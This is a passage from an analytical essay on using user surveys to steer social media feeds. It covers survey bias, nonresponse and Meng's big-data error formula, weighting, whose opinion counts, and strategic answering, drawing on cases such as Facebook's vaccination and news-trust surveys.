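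Carson cites a review of experiments that compared imaginary payments with real ones. In the median experiment, people offered 1.35 times as much when the payment was imaginary, although a few experiments found far larger gaps. In his own review of 83 studies, survey estimates averaged 0.89 times those based on behavior, such as how far people traveled to fish. This gives some support to survey answers about things people use, but it can't validate answers about a wilderness they will never visit. Real ballots are a better comparison for those answers. Carson reports that surveys predicted the vote well in the few American cases where they closely matched a ballot measure.

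Critics also point to a survey in which people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. If the number of birds doesn't affect people's answers, those answers can't be careful estimates of the benefits. Carson replies that the survey described all three figures as a small part of the bird population, from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%." When a later survey compared 1% of the population with 10%, people offered significantly more to save the larger share.

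Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, called Hausman's review selective but did not consider the debate settled in the method's favor. The evidence justifies more confidence in answers about a specific proposal with a visible cost than in answers to a vague question with no cost. "Is this post good for the world?" is vague, and the person answering gives up nothing and has little reason to think the answer will change anything.

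Overstatement does less harm when a platform only wants to compare posts, because the order stays the same if everyone exaggerates by the same amount. But the order can change if people exaggerate more about some posts than others, for example by praising a science lecture because it seems like the right thing to do. This tendency to give answers that make a good impression is called social desirability bias.

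Survey answers can shift easily. In an experiment that Nyborg describes, Ajzen, Brown and Rosenthal asked people to unscramble 45 sentences before a valuation survey. For some people, 30 of the sentences were about altruism, such as "Sara likes to help others," while for others, 30 were individualistic. The altruistic sentences raised the amount people would pay for a public good of little personal relevance, but not for a private good.

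Nyborg took this as a sign that the sentences had prompted people to think as citizens. People with no settled opinion about the public good may also have picked up an attitude from the exercise. Either way, a platform that asks a collective question after a page about protecting its community should expect different answers than if it asked the question alone.

### What young adults click and what they choose

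In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied these differences with a simulated news feed. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided 10 coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed.

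The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. However, the researchers had kept only people whose stated and revealed preferences differed: those who engaged with low-quality news in the first feed but then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. The sample therefore can't show how common this gap is, and the selection helped produce the result.

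The coins also measured a personal preference, since they represented what participants wanted in their own feeds. Participants reacted to posts against a timer but could think before allocating their coins. The difference may therefore be between quick and considered judgments about what they want as users.

The interviews came closer to a collective question. Each participant chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and described the values that should guide that person's feed. They then built the feed from 15 posts. These feeds were less similar to a feed ranked by engagement than randomly generated feeds were. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, so asking people what a feed should contain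 did not produce an echo chamber.

Kim and colleagues used fictional people partly to reduce social desirability bias, and their survey avoided labels such as "divisive content," so participants didn't have to admit to their own bad habits. But designing an ideal feed for somebody else may also encourage respectable choices, especially just after listing the values it should reflect.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two of them had decided to think like a social media company, and one explained that a company's goal would be to keep people on the site for as long as possible. These two had the same posts and much the same instructions as everyone else, but took a different role and made different choices. This fits Nyborg's idea that the role matters, though two people are very little evidence.

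The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they mistakenly chose attention-grabbing posts. This illustrates Sagoff's claim that judgments can be wrong in a way that wants can't, since choosing those posts wouldn't have been a mistake if they had simply wanted them. A model trained on their choices would learn to promote posts they were trying to avoid.

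### Adding up the answers

Suppose that turning off autoplay after midnight is worth $4 a month to Martin and $2 to Ruth. A survey asks what the change is worth, without saying to whom:

| Who each person has in mind | Martin's answer | Ruth's answer | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both think of themselves | $4 | $2 | $6 | $3 |
| Martin thinks of himself, Ruth of both | $4 | $6 | $10 | $5 |
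| Both think of both | $6 | $6 | $12 | $6 |

The true total is $6. The platform should add the answers if everyone answers personally and average them if everyone answers for the group, but neither method works when some people do each. The $10 in the middle row counts Martin's $4 twice, once in his own answer and once in Ruth's. If the change cost $8 a month, the platform would go ahead even though the change would cost more than it was worth.

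Nyborg uses a similar two-person case to show that this can happen even when both people think everyone should count equally. Telling respondents to leave out their concern for others might not solve the problem, because many aren't used to separating their own interests from their views about what is right. Nyborg also hesitates to train people to think more selfishly about nature, since shared resources depend on people's willingness to consider more than their own interests.

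Double counting can also occur under the single-ranking account. Suppose Ruth is happier when Martin is better off by his own standards. Curtis and McConnell note that including this kind of altruism doesn't change whether a project passes a cost-benefit test, provided the analysis is complete. If Martin gains $4 from a change but pays $5 for it, his net loss makes Ruth worse off too. Asking her only about the benefits creates the error, because it counts her pleasure at his gain but not her regret about what he pays.

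The result can change if Ruth wants Martin in bed by midnight whatever he prefers. His answer doesn't include her wish, and whether a platform should count it is the moral question that Dworkin and Harsanyi disputed.

If Sagoff is right, these sums are the wrong way to decide public questions. Keat repeats Sagoff's comparison with a criminal trial, where it would be absurd to decide guilt by measuring which verdict the jurors preferred before hearing the evidence. Sagoff wanted legislators to debate public questions and then vote. His view therefore favors a deliberative panel over a one-tap survey. It still allows people's verdicts to be counted once they have heard each other's reasons. A platform couldn't hold a debate about every post, but it could hold one about the rule for a whole category, such as videos of strangers.

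### An experiment that would decide

A large platform could compare the accounts directly, for example by testing a two-week rule that keeps videos of strangers filmed without permission out of recommended feeds. Each participant would choose for or against the rule, and each choice would have the same 1-in-100 chance of taking effect. The rule would apply to the participant alone, to 100 users, or to 10,000. The other users would all be strangers, so that nobody chose the rule for the sake of their own social life.

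Before choosing, half the participants would see an on-screen prompt to think as customers picking a product, and the other half would see a prompt to think as community members making a rule. Both halves would face the same choice with the same consequences. Some people in each half would also learn that nobody, including the company, could connect the choice to their account.

| What the researchers change | If people have one ranking | If people have two rankings |
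|---|---|---|
| The rule covers more users | Support changes in the same way after either screen | Support changes only after the community screen |
| The opening screen | No effect | Support changes, even when the same number of users is affected |

If the community screen's effect shrank when choices became anonymous, at least part of it would come from people wanting to look good. If people who saw the customer screen became much more supportive as the rule covered more users, that would be strong evidence for the economists' account, because they would be showing concern for others without being reminded to act as citizens.

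Sagoff's claim is harder to test. Researchers could offer people money to accept the outcome they had rejected, since someone who has made a moral judgment might refuse any amount. But Nyborg shows that a person who weighs everyone's well-being could also refuse, because no private payment would make up for a loss to so many others. Researchers would learn more by giving some participants a relevant fact, such as how many people in these videos had asked for their removal, and seeing who changed their minds, but someone with an ordinary preference might respond to the same fact.

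If the opening screen affected people's answers, platforms would need to tell people in every survey whether to answer for themselves or for everyone, and keep the two sets of answers separate. Otherwise, they could concentrate on describing each option and how many people it would affect.

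## Who answers and who is left out

Telling people which role to take improves only the answers of those who respond, and most users who see a survey in an app scroll past it. A smaller number seek out chances to be heard, reporting posts and joining every campaign. Many other people never see the survey because they have left the platform, never joined it or are too young.

A company that knows enough about the users who ignore a survey can partly correct for their absence. It can also limit the influence of eager volunteers by choosing respondents at random, but both methods still leave out people without an account.

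### How a small difference misleads a large survey

Ten million answers from a billion users sound like enough to settle any question. Whether they do depends mostly on how answering is related to opinion. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that the error of a survey average is always the product of three factors. In simplified notation, Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, wrote it like this:

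Error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In the formula, the error is the survey's average minus the true average for everyone, f is the share of the population who answer, σ is the spread of opinion, and ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. If people who like the app are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the app looks more popular than it is. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any group and any way of collecting answers, provided people report their opinions truthfully.

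Suppose half of a billion users think the app is good for the world, and 10 million users answer. Then f is 0.01, the square root is 9.95, and σ is 0.5, as it always is for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. If ρ is 0.005:

Error = 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

The survey would show 52.5 percent support instead of 50. That 2.5-point error is typical of a random sample of 400 people who all answer, so the 10 million answers would be about as accurate as those 400. The standard margin of error, which assumes a random sample, would be 0.03 points, so the company would be very confident in a figure that was off by 2.5 points.

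A correlation of 0.005 between supporting the app and answering is tiny. In this example, it means that 1.05 percent of the app's supporters answered, compared with 0.95 percent of everyone else. The company couldn't see that difference in its records, because it doesn't know the opinions of the users who didn't answer.

Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering surveys before the 2016 American presidential election and supporting Donald Trump, whose voters were slightly underrepresented. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

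Collecting more answers may not help. If the company showed its survey to four times as many users and both groups kept answering at the same rates, it would get 40 million answers and still find 52.5 percent support. The larger f would shrink one factor in Meng's formula, but ρ would double and cancel the gain.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

Researchers can rarely check an opinion survey against the truth, but they can check vaccination surveys because governments counted the doses. From January 2021, a COVID-19 survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran with Facebook asked Americans whether they had been vaccinated. Each day, Facebook invited a random selection of its users with a notice at the top of their feeds, and about 250,000 people answered each week.

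Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues found in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* that the survey's May 2021 estimate of the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose was 17 percentage points above the official figure. They calculated that a week of responses in April gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 respondents was off by 4.2 points in May.

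If 60 percent of adults had received a dose, an error of 17 points would mean that vaccinated people were a little more than twice as likely as others to be in the survey. This was partly because the survey underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. They were still underrepresented by nearly 20 points after Facebook adjusted the results, because the adjustment left out education and race.

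Including them would probably not have been enough. The Census Bureau adjusted its own survey of about 75,000 people for both, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted a March wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll by age and gender alone, its estimate was only 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for the Facebook survey at the time. This suggests that the smaller poll was more accurate mainly because of whom it recruited, rather than how it weighted their answers.

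The international version of the Facebook survey did worse in India. Its errors averaged 37 percent between May and September 2021, compared with 14 percent for a survey about a tenth of its size, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. But small surveys can be badly wrong too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Twenty-nine differed from the official rates by a statistically significant amount, and 24 of those were too high. The median error was 9.8 points.

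The researchers who ran the American survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but thought the criticism ignored the survey's purpose. They had designed it to detect changes over time and differences between places, and a constant bias cancels out of such comparisons. By early May, its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the official ranking (1 would mean the same order). According to Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, even in late March, when the states were hard to tell apart, ranking them as accurately would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. Bradley and colleagues replied that the bias was not constant, since the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

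As with exaggerated answers, a bias that is the same for every post doesn't change the order of a feed, but one that varies by post can. Suppose people who dislike street fights swipe away before a survey can appear, while people who dislike a recipe read to the end. Ratings of the street fight would then come mostly from people who like it. An estimate of how many people want the app to exist isn't compared with anything, so all of the bias remains in it.

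### How many people answer

Platforms seldom publish response rates. About 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the users invited to the COVID survey on a given day answered it (Andridge 2023, *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates*). Kuaishou users click on fewer than 2 percent of the questions they see, even though a one-tap question in the feed should get more answers than the COVID survey, which sent people to a questionnaire outside Facebook. For comparison, the Census Bureau's response rate was about 7 percent.

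Meta's recent publications give the number of survey answers but not the response rate. Bakhshi and colleagues report 198,843 answers to their three survey questions but not how many people saw the questions, and Meta writes that its interest survey brings in thousands of answers a day. Either count could come from a response rate of 1 percent or 20 percent.

Survey results can be accurate despite a low response rate. If supporters and critics both answer 1 percent of the time, the low rate doesn't skew the average. But a company with a 1 percent response rate has very little evidence that the two groups respond equally often.

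### Weighting by the chance of answering

The usual correction is to estimate how likely each person was to answer, and then give more weight to the answers of people who seldom do:

Weight = 1 / estimated chance of answering

Suppose a platform has 1,000 heavy users, of whom 80 percent like a new rule, and 1,000 light users, of whom 40 percent do. True support is 60 percent. If 4 percent of the heavy users and 1 percent of the light users answer a survey, the company gets 40 answers from heavy users and 10 from light users, and support appears to be 72 percent. Giving each heavy user who answered a weight of 25 and each light user who answered a weight of 100 makes the two groups count equally and brings the estimate back to 60 percent.

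In their study of survey questions, Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each user's chance of answering from age, region, time on the platform, and how much the person watched and engaged. They then weighted the responses so that respondents resembled all users on these traits. After weighting, the averages for respondents and for all users differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every trait. They also limited the influence of people with extreme estimated chances. Otherwise, a user with a 1-in-10,000 chance of answering would count as 10,000 people, and one careless tap could change the result.

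TikTok's correction also accounts for the video. Yu and colleagues trained a model on everyone who had received a survey, to predict whether a particular user would answer one after a particular video. The model makes separate predictions for the satisfaction survey and the surveys about sexual and inappropriate content, since someone may be willing to rate their satisfaction with a video but skip a question about nudity.

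Weighting by recorded traits works when people with the same traits hold similar opinions whether or not they answer. It fails when opinion affects who answers. For example, an app might have 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 users who open it every day but wish it did not exist, all with the same age, region and usage. If 3 percent of the enthusiasts and 1 percent of the others answer, the company receives 30 answers in favor of the app and 10 against. It sees 2,000 similar users with a 2 percent response rate, so it gives every answer a weight of 50. Both before and after weighting, the survey shows 25 percent wanting the app gone, when the true share is 50 percent.

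Andridge suspects that something like this happened in the vaccination surveys. People who opposed vaccines may have been less willing to answer a questionnaire about the pandemic, and people who distrusted the government may have ignored one from the Census Bureau. Users who distrust a platform have a similar reason to ignore its surveys, particularly when the survey asks whether the company is good for the world. Resentment could also make some people more eager to answer, so the direction of the error isn't obvious.

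A company can at least find out how bad the error might be. Andridge uses a model to predict respondents' opinions from traits such as age and education, and then compares the average prediction for respondents with the average for everyone else. If respondents look more favorable on paper, their real opinions are probably more favorable too, but by how much depends on what drove them to answer:

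Shift in opinion = k × gap between the average predictions

Let r be the correlation between the predictions and respondents' opinions. Then k equals r if answering depends only on the recorded traits, and 1/r if it depends only on opinion. Suppose 70 percent of respondents favor the app, r is 0.5, and the predictions vary equally in both groups but average 0.2 standard deviations lower for nonrespondents. Then k is between 0.5 and 2, so nonrespondents' average opinion is 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations lower, and between 66 and 55 percent of them favor the app.

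The survey can't show where in that range the truth is, but reporting "between 55 and 66 percent" is more honest than reporting 70. Andridge found that the method would have shown the direction of the error in the vaccination surveys and put useful limits on its size. But the method needs good predictions. If r were 0.1, k could be anything from 0.1 to 10. Platforms know far more about their users than age and education, but that knowledge helps only if it predicts the opinion in question, and Ruth's usage record doesn't.

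A more direct check is to pay some of the people who ignored the survey to answer it. A company could choose 2,000 of them at random and offer each $20. If 70 percent of the original respondents favored the app but only 55 percent of the paid group did, the company would know that its weights had not corrected for who chose to answer. Some people would still refuse, but a follow-up answered by 60 percent of those chosen would leave much less room for error than a survey answered by 2 percent.

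### People who seek the survey out

Suppose a platform with a million users proposes a new rule and lets anyone comment. Two thousand users hate it, and half of them write in. Another 600,000 mildly approve, and one in 2,000 of them writes in. The company receives 1,000 comments against the rule and 300 in favor, although supporters outnumber opponents by 300 to one. Facebook's voting system was open to this problem, because 7,000 comments could trigger a vote.

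Volunteers are better than a random sample for finding out about rare harms. Half a million people have watched the supermarket video, which shows two people. A survey of 1,000 viewers would almost certainly miss both of them, while an open reporting form lets them explain what happened. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing evaluations of AI systems on reports that individuals choose to submit after a system is in use.

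A company can use the number of reports to decide where to look, but that number is a poor measure of how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. A platform could use reports to discover problems and then ask a random sample of people about them.

### People who left, never joined or are too young

The American COVID survey adjusted for people who don't use Facebook. *Weights and Methodology Brief for the COVID-19 Symptom Survey* (Barkay, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook first weighted respondents to resemble its adult users, then adjusted those weights to match the whole adult population by state, age and gender. One respondent might represent 100 adults, while another, from a group that seldom answers, might represent 500. Facebook calculated the weights without seeing anyone's answers. The universities sent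 it random ID numbers for the people who had finished the survey, and it sent back the weights.

Under this method, a 50-year-old woman in Ohio who uses Facebook stands in for one who doesn't, which assumes that having an account makes no difference to the answer. That may be reasonable when the question is whether she has a fever, but having an account is one of the best clues to whether she thinks Facebook should exist. Among the American college students, non-users were much more negative about the platforms than users were.

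An app can also look more popular over time because unhappy users leave. Suppose 40 of an app's 100 users wish it did not exist, and 15 of those 40 manage to leave. Of the 85 who remain, 25 (29 percent) wish it did not exist. A survey in the app would show discontent falling from 40 to 29 percent, although nobody had changed their mind. X has lost enough American users that this effect could be substantial there.

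Researchers have several ways to reach the people an app can't:

| Method | Whom it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel recruited by mail from a list of addresses | Non-users, including people without internet access | Expensive, with few respondents for any one platform |
| Repeated surveys of the same outside panel | People who leave between one survey and the next | Slow, because few people leave in any one year |
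| Emails to former users | Many people who left recently | The angriest are probably the least likely to reply |

The Axios-Ipsos poll used the first of these methods. Ipsos recruits its panel by mail and gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection. In one wave, 21 respondents came from this offline group, which no in-app survey can include. Leaving them out would have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

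Drawing a sample from addresses isn't enough. The Census Bureau did this, but it could invite only the roughly 80 percent of households for which it had an email address or cell phone number, and more than nine in ten of those it invited didn't respond. The Axios-Ipsos poll used a carefully recruited panel and performed well, but it was still off by 4.2 points in May.

With a panel that is surveyed repeatedly, such as the one behind the Neely Center's index, researchers can also identify people who used X last year but have since quit, and ask them why they left and whether they would like the site to disappear for others too. These groups would be small. If 5 percent of a panel of 2,000 had left a platform in the past year, that would be 100 people, and a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Pooling several years of responses would reduce that margin.

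A platform could email many more former users, and could do so within weeks of their leaving. An outside organization would be a better sender, because people who have just quit a service may take a message from that service as an attempt to win them back.

Children are harder to include. The COVID survey invited only adults, and an in-app survey with the same rule would leave out teenagers who spend hours a day on the platform. Asking parents is easier, but they may not share their children's views, and in the Harris polls parents were more negative about TikTok than young adults were. Researchers can survey teenagers directly with their parents' consent, or ask 18-year-olds what they would have wanted at 14. The 18-year-olds can answer freely, but they would be describing the app as it was four years ago.

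### Models that stand in for the missing

The survey prediction models that platforms already use are a kind of artificial respondent. Li and colleagues treat questionnaire answers as direct evidence of a user's true satisfaction, which is sensible for the users who answered. But the model that predicts everyone else's answers is trained on theirs, so if their opinions differ from those of users with similar records who didn't answer, its predictions for everyone else will be biased.

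A model can better estimate what nonrespondents think when they have left something in their own words. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to predict customer satisfaction from the transcripts of 8,880 customer service sessions. Customers returned a survey after only 537 sessions (6 percent). The predicted scores averaged 3.62 for those sessions and 2.91 for the rest, so the surveys alone would have made customers seem considerably happier than the transcripts suggest.

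The researchers could check the predictions only for customers who had given a rating. If silent customers express frustration differently, for example by becoming brief and polite, the model's predictions for them could be wrong without anyone noticing. Still, the gap is large, and it is based on what the silent customers wrote.

Someone who ignores a question about a video has written nothing, and a person without an account has left no record on the platform. A company could ask a language model to answer as a 45-year-old who quit Facebook two years ago. The model would have to rely on what it had learned from other people's writing, but most people who quit an app never write about it. Running the model 100,000 times would produce a tiny margin of error, but this would measure only the model's consistency.

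Researchers can test how well a model simulates former users' answers. They could survey former users through an outside panel, keep the answers hidden from the model, and compare its predictions with the real answers. The comparison should use questions on which former and current users disagree, since a model that merely repeats the average opinion would do well on the others. A model that did well could estimate former users' opinions between surveys, but the company would have to keep running the panel to know whether the model was still accurate.

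### Which public

Better sampling can't settle whose opinion a survey ought to measure. In *Who is the public?*, an essay about public feedback on AI, Dai (2026) considers several candidates, including a product's users. Dai has studied posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT as evidence of what its users care about, but notes that "ChatGPT users" is a very particular choice of public. At a workshop Dai ran in Berkeley in August 2026, another researcher presented polls in which AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that surveyed only its users would have wrongly concluded that the public was positive about AI.

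Another option is to ask people who take part in studies and polls. Dai points out that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that it's unclear how this affects who signs up. Dai would trust polls for a rough sense of the public mood but not for precise percentages. The last option is to hear from anyone who wants to report something, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as using volunteers.

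*AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that scholars of democracy and AI have concentrated too much on deliberation and on choosing participants by lottery, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behavior. A random sample exists only for as long as the survey, while a parents' association or a union of video creators can follow an issue for years, notice when a company breaks a promise and organize a response. Such groups don't represent everyone, however, so they are better at holding a company to account than at showing what most people want.

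For a survey, the most defensible boundary is the set of people whom the proposed change would affect, which differs from one question to the next:

| Proposed change | People to ask | Whom an in-app survey would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn autoplay off for everyone | Current users and those who left recently | People who quit because of autoplay |
| Stop promoting videos of strangers | Everyone in the places where people film them | People in the videos who have no account |
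| Remove TikTok from one university for a year | All of its students | Students who don't use TikTok |
| Demote false claims about how to vote | Everyone who lives under the elected government | Residents without an account |

A company with a global platform also has to decide how to combine results from different countries. Suppose it has 400 million users in one country, where 30 percent want a new rule, and 20 million in another, where 80 percent do. Counting every user equally gives 32 percent support, while counting the two countries equally gives 55 percent. The first method lets the larger country decide for the smaller one, and the second gives each user in the smaller country 20 times as much influence as a user in the larger one.

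No sampling method can determine which of these totals to use. Often the company can avoid the choice by applying the rule in one country and not in the other. Meta recruited a separate sample in each country for its forums, which makes that possible. When a rule has to be the same everywhere, the company should decide how to combine the countries before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever total it prefers.

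## Do answers stay honest once they steer the feed?

Even if a company surveys exactly the right people, their answers may change once they learn how the answers are used. If a platform announces that it will show a video less often when users call it bad for the world, some users will give strategic responses, which are answers chosen for their effect rather than their truth. For example, someone with a grudge against the person who filmed the supermarket quarrel might call all of that person's videos bad. Creators may also change their videos to get better answers, perhaps by adding a caption about kindness to the same shouting match. Even if every user is honest and no creator changes anything, the ranking will favor videos that the survey prediction model overrates.

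These problems need different remedies. A voting rule that makes lying pointless won't detect a misleading caption, and a ranking can still favor posts that its model overrates even if respondents become more honest.

### Exaggeration under an average

Five users are deciding how much of a shared feed should be local news. They want 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90 percent. If they all answer honestly and the platform takes the average, the share is 52 percent. But the user who wants 60 can raise the average to exactly 60 by answering 100.

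The others can do the same. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the answers become 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, which average 50. That average is reasonable, but four of the five answers are false, and anyone who had stayed honest would have had less influence than the rest.

The median, or middle answer, removes the temptation to exaggerate. If everyone answers honestly, the median is 50. The user who wants 60 is above the middle, so answering 100 leaves the median at 50, and answering below 50 would move it further from 60. She can't do better than tell the truth, whatever the others say. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with first showing, in 1948, that the median has this property.

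The result depends on people having single-peaked preferences, which means each person has a favorite point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considered rules that ask people only for their favorite point. If such a rule is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike, and never chooses an outcome when everyone would prefer another, it must be a median, sometimes with fixed ballots that the organizers add in advance.

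Those fixed ballots can protect a minority. Suppose three of the five users want only local news and two want none. The plain median is 100 percent, so the two get nothing they asked for. If the platform adds fixed ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the median of the nine ballots is 60 percent, which matches the share of users who want local news. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) showed that a strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike, and whose result never jumps when an answer changes slightly, can be proportional in this way only if its fixed ballots are evenly spread. With these fixed ballots, the result in the original example is still 50.

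Many decisions about a platform don't fit on one scale. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to such decisions when at least three options could win and voters may rank them in any order. Any rule that then picks a single winner without using chance either lets one voter decide everything or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying.

For example, a platform might ask whether to leave political posts alone, demote the insulting ones, or remove them all. Ruth's first choice is to demote the insulting ones, and her last is to remove all political posts. If she expects few people to share her first choice, her best answer is to leave the posts alone, because that could prevent their removal. The platform would then record her as satisfied with its feed.

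Even on a single scale, someone might want to follow an election closely or not at all, and be most annoyed by a feed with a little politics. A median also ignores how far people are from the middle. The result would be the same if the user who wants 90 percent wanted 51. Using a median stops people from exaggerating their own answers, but not from adding fake ones. Two fake accounts that answer 100 would move the five users' median from 50 to 60.

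### When a survey matters

When a question has only two options and the answers are simply counted, people can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. Someone who wants a rule and answers "no" only makes the rule less likely. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, argue that this holds for an advisory survey as well as a binding vote, as long as people care about the decision and think there is some chance, however small, that their answers might influence it. They call such a question consequential.

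If people are sure that nothing depends on their answers, they have no reason to lie or to think carefully. Economic theory then makes no prediction about what they will say, because every answer serves them equally well. By this argument, a platform that hides the purpose of its survey to keep people honest may get careless answers.

A water supply plan in Rhode Island allowed a fairly clean comparison between survey answers and votes. A survey asked people about the plan before officials decided what to do, and residents later voted on it. At a cost of $250, 48 percent supported the plan in the survey and 46 percent did in the vote, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Carson, Groves and List (2014) also report in *Consequentiality* that the results of a field experiment with votes on a public good fit the theory.

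However, a yes-or-no question isn't enough by itself to keep answers honest. Carson adds that payment must be compulsory if the plan goes ahead, and that the question must be a take-it-or-leave-it offer that doesn't affect later offers. Surveys about posts usually fail both conditions. Users pay nothing for calling a rival's video bad for the world, and because platforms keep asking and adjusting, a user might reject a mild rule in the hope of a stricter one later.

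Questions about optional features invite a different kind of exaggeration. If a company asks whether people would use a chronological feed, anyone who might want one has an incentive to say yes, because that makes the company more likely to build it and doesn't commit them to using it. Carson and Groves use the same reasoning to explain why surveys overpredict sales of new products. People who expect to pay according to their answers have the opposite incentive. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted in 1954 that they would pretend to care less about a public good than they did.

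A platform could come closer to the theory's conditions by asking, "Should we stop recommending videos of strangers filmed without permission, to everyone including you, for the next year?" It would have to say how the answers will affect the decision. Everyone would lose some entertaining videos under the rule, and the fixed term would leave less room for bargaining. But a yes-or-no question shows only which side someone is on, so the platform would need to ask many more to learn how strict people want the rule to be.

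### Facebook's two questions about trust

In January 2018, Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, publicly announced that the company had asked a representative sample of American users about news sources and would use their answers in ranking. Publishers that people trusted might reach more users, and others fewer. By August, Facebook had extended the policy to seven more countries.

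In Facebook's two-question survey, people reported which websites on a list they had heard of and how much they trusted each one, on a five-point scale from "entirely" to "not at all," according to Nieman Lab (2018). Mosseri explained that Facebook was looking for sources trusted by people with a wide range of reading habits, so a publisher couldn't score well on the loyalty of its own readers alone.

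Mosseri also described the survey's defenses in posts that AdvertiseMint, an advertising agency, quoted on its blog. Nobody could volunteer to rate a publisher. Facebook chose new people at random every day and adjusted the results to represent the population. A campaign telling its supporters to rate a website highly would therefore reach few people Facebook had invited.

Facebook had more trouble with a system that anyone could use. In August 2018, The Washington Post reported that some users had been falsely flagging news stories as untrue. The South China Morning Post reprinted the article as *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook product manager Tessa Lyons said people did this because they disagreed with a story or wanted to target its publisher. The company had begun to predict how reliable each user's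 reports were, on a scale from zero to one. According to PR Daily's *Facebook continues to fight fake news with user ‘trust scores’*, Facebook denied keeping a single central score for each person but acknowledged having a system for dealing with illegitimate reports.

Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, tested whether people would also answer Facebook's two questions strategically. They asked 984 Americans about 30 websites each: ten mainstream news sites, ten that were strongly partisan and misleading, and ten that published mostly false stories. They told a random half of the participants that they would share the overall results with Facebook so that more people would see content from the trusted sites.

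| | Participants who didn't know | Participants who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with professional fact-checkers' ratings | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| The same, Democrats only | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| The same, Republicans only | 0.73 | 0.69 |

None of these differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Participants rated mainstream sites about 0.7 points above the others on the five-point scale, and knowing about Facebook didn't significantly change that gap. Knowing about Facebook did slightly widen the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of the same site, which suggests that some people answered strategically. Epstein and colleagues found this wider gap in an analysis they hadn't planned, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

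The strategic answers did little harm because both parties exaggerated by about the same amount and the researchers gave each party equal weight. If Democrats raise a site's rating by 0.1 and Republicans lower it by 0.1, the equally weighted average stays the same. If 70 percent of the answers came from Democrats and the platform didn't correct for that, the average would rise by 0.04. If only one party exaggerated, equal weights wouldn't cancel the effect.

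This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from ordinary people answering an academic survey once. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform itself asked. No politician or publisher was telling supporters what to say, which could happen if the survey became a permanent part of the feed.

### Learning to please the score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Facebook's trust score was vulnerable to this because participants in the experiment recognized only about 30 percent of the websites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. A publisher might have been able to raise its score by advertising its name, without improving its reporting. It's unclear whether any publisher tried.

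The score could also be unfair to newer publishers. Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?* warned that it might favor traditional brands over newer online ones that also do good journalism. Counting only people who recognize a site would make the score worse, because the people who know a fake news site are often the ones who believe it. Epstein and colleagues suggest showing people sample articles first, or asking them to rate articles without naming the source. Both methods take more of each respondent's time.

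Scoring individual videos gives creators more to experiment with. Suppose a model has learned that people tend to approve of videos with calm narration, and someone adds calm narration to an advertisement for a fake cure. The ad's predicted approval will rise whether or not viewers believe it, but their actual survey answers will become more favorable only if they do. New survey answers would reveal the problem if viewers see through the ad, but if they believe it, the company would need a medical expert.

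The damage can grow as other creators copy what works. For example, a model might pick out 170 videos as likely to please viewers. Eighty of them are good, and 80 percent of viewers approve of them. The other 90 only resemble good videos, and 50 percent approve, so overall approval is 64 percent. If imitators increase the number of lookalikes from 90 to 400, approval falls to 55 percent, while a model trained on the old answers still predicts 64.

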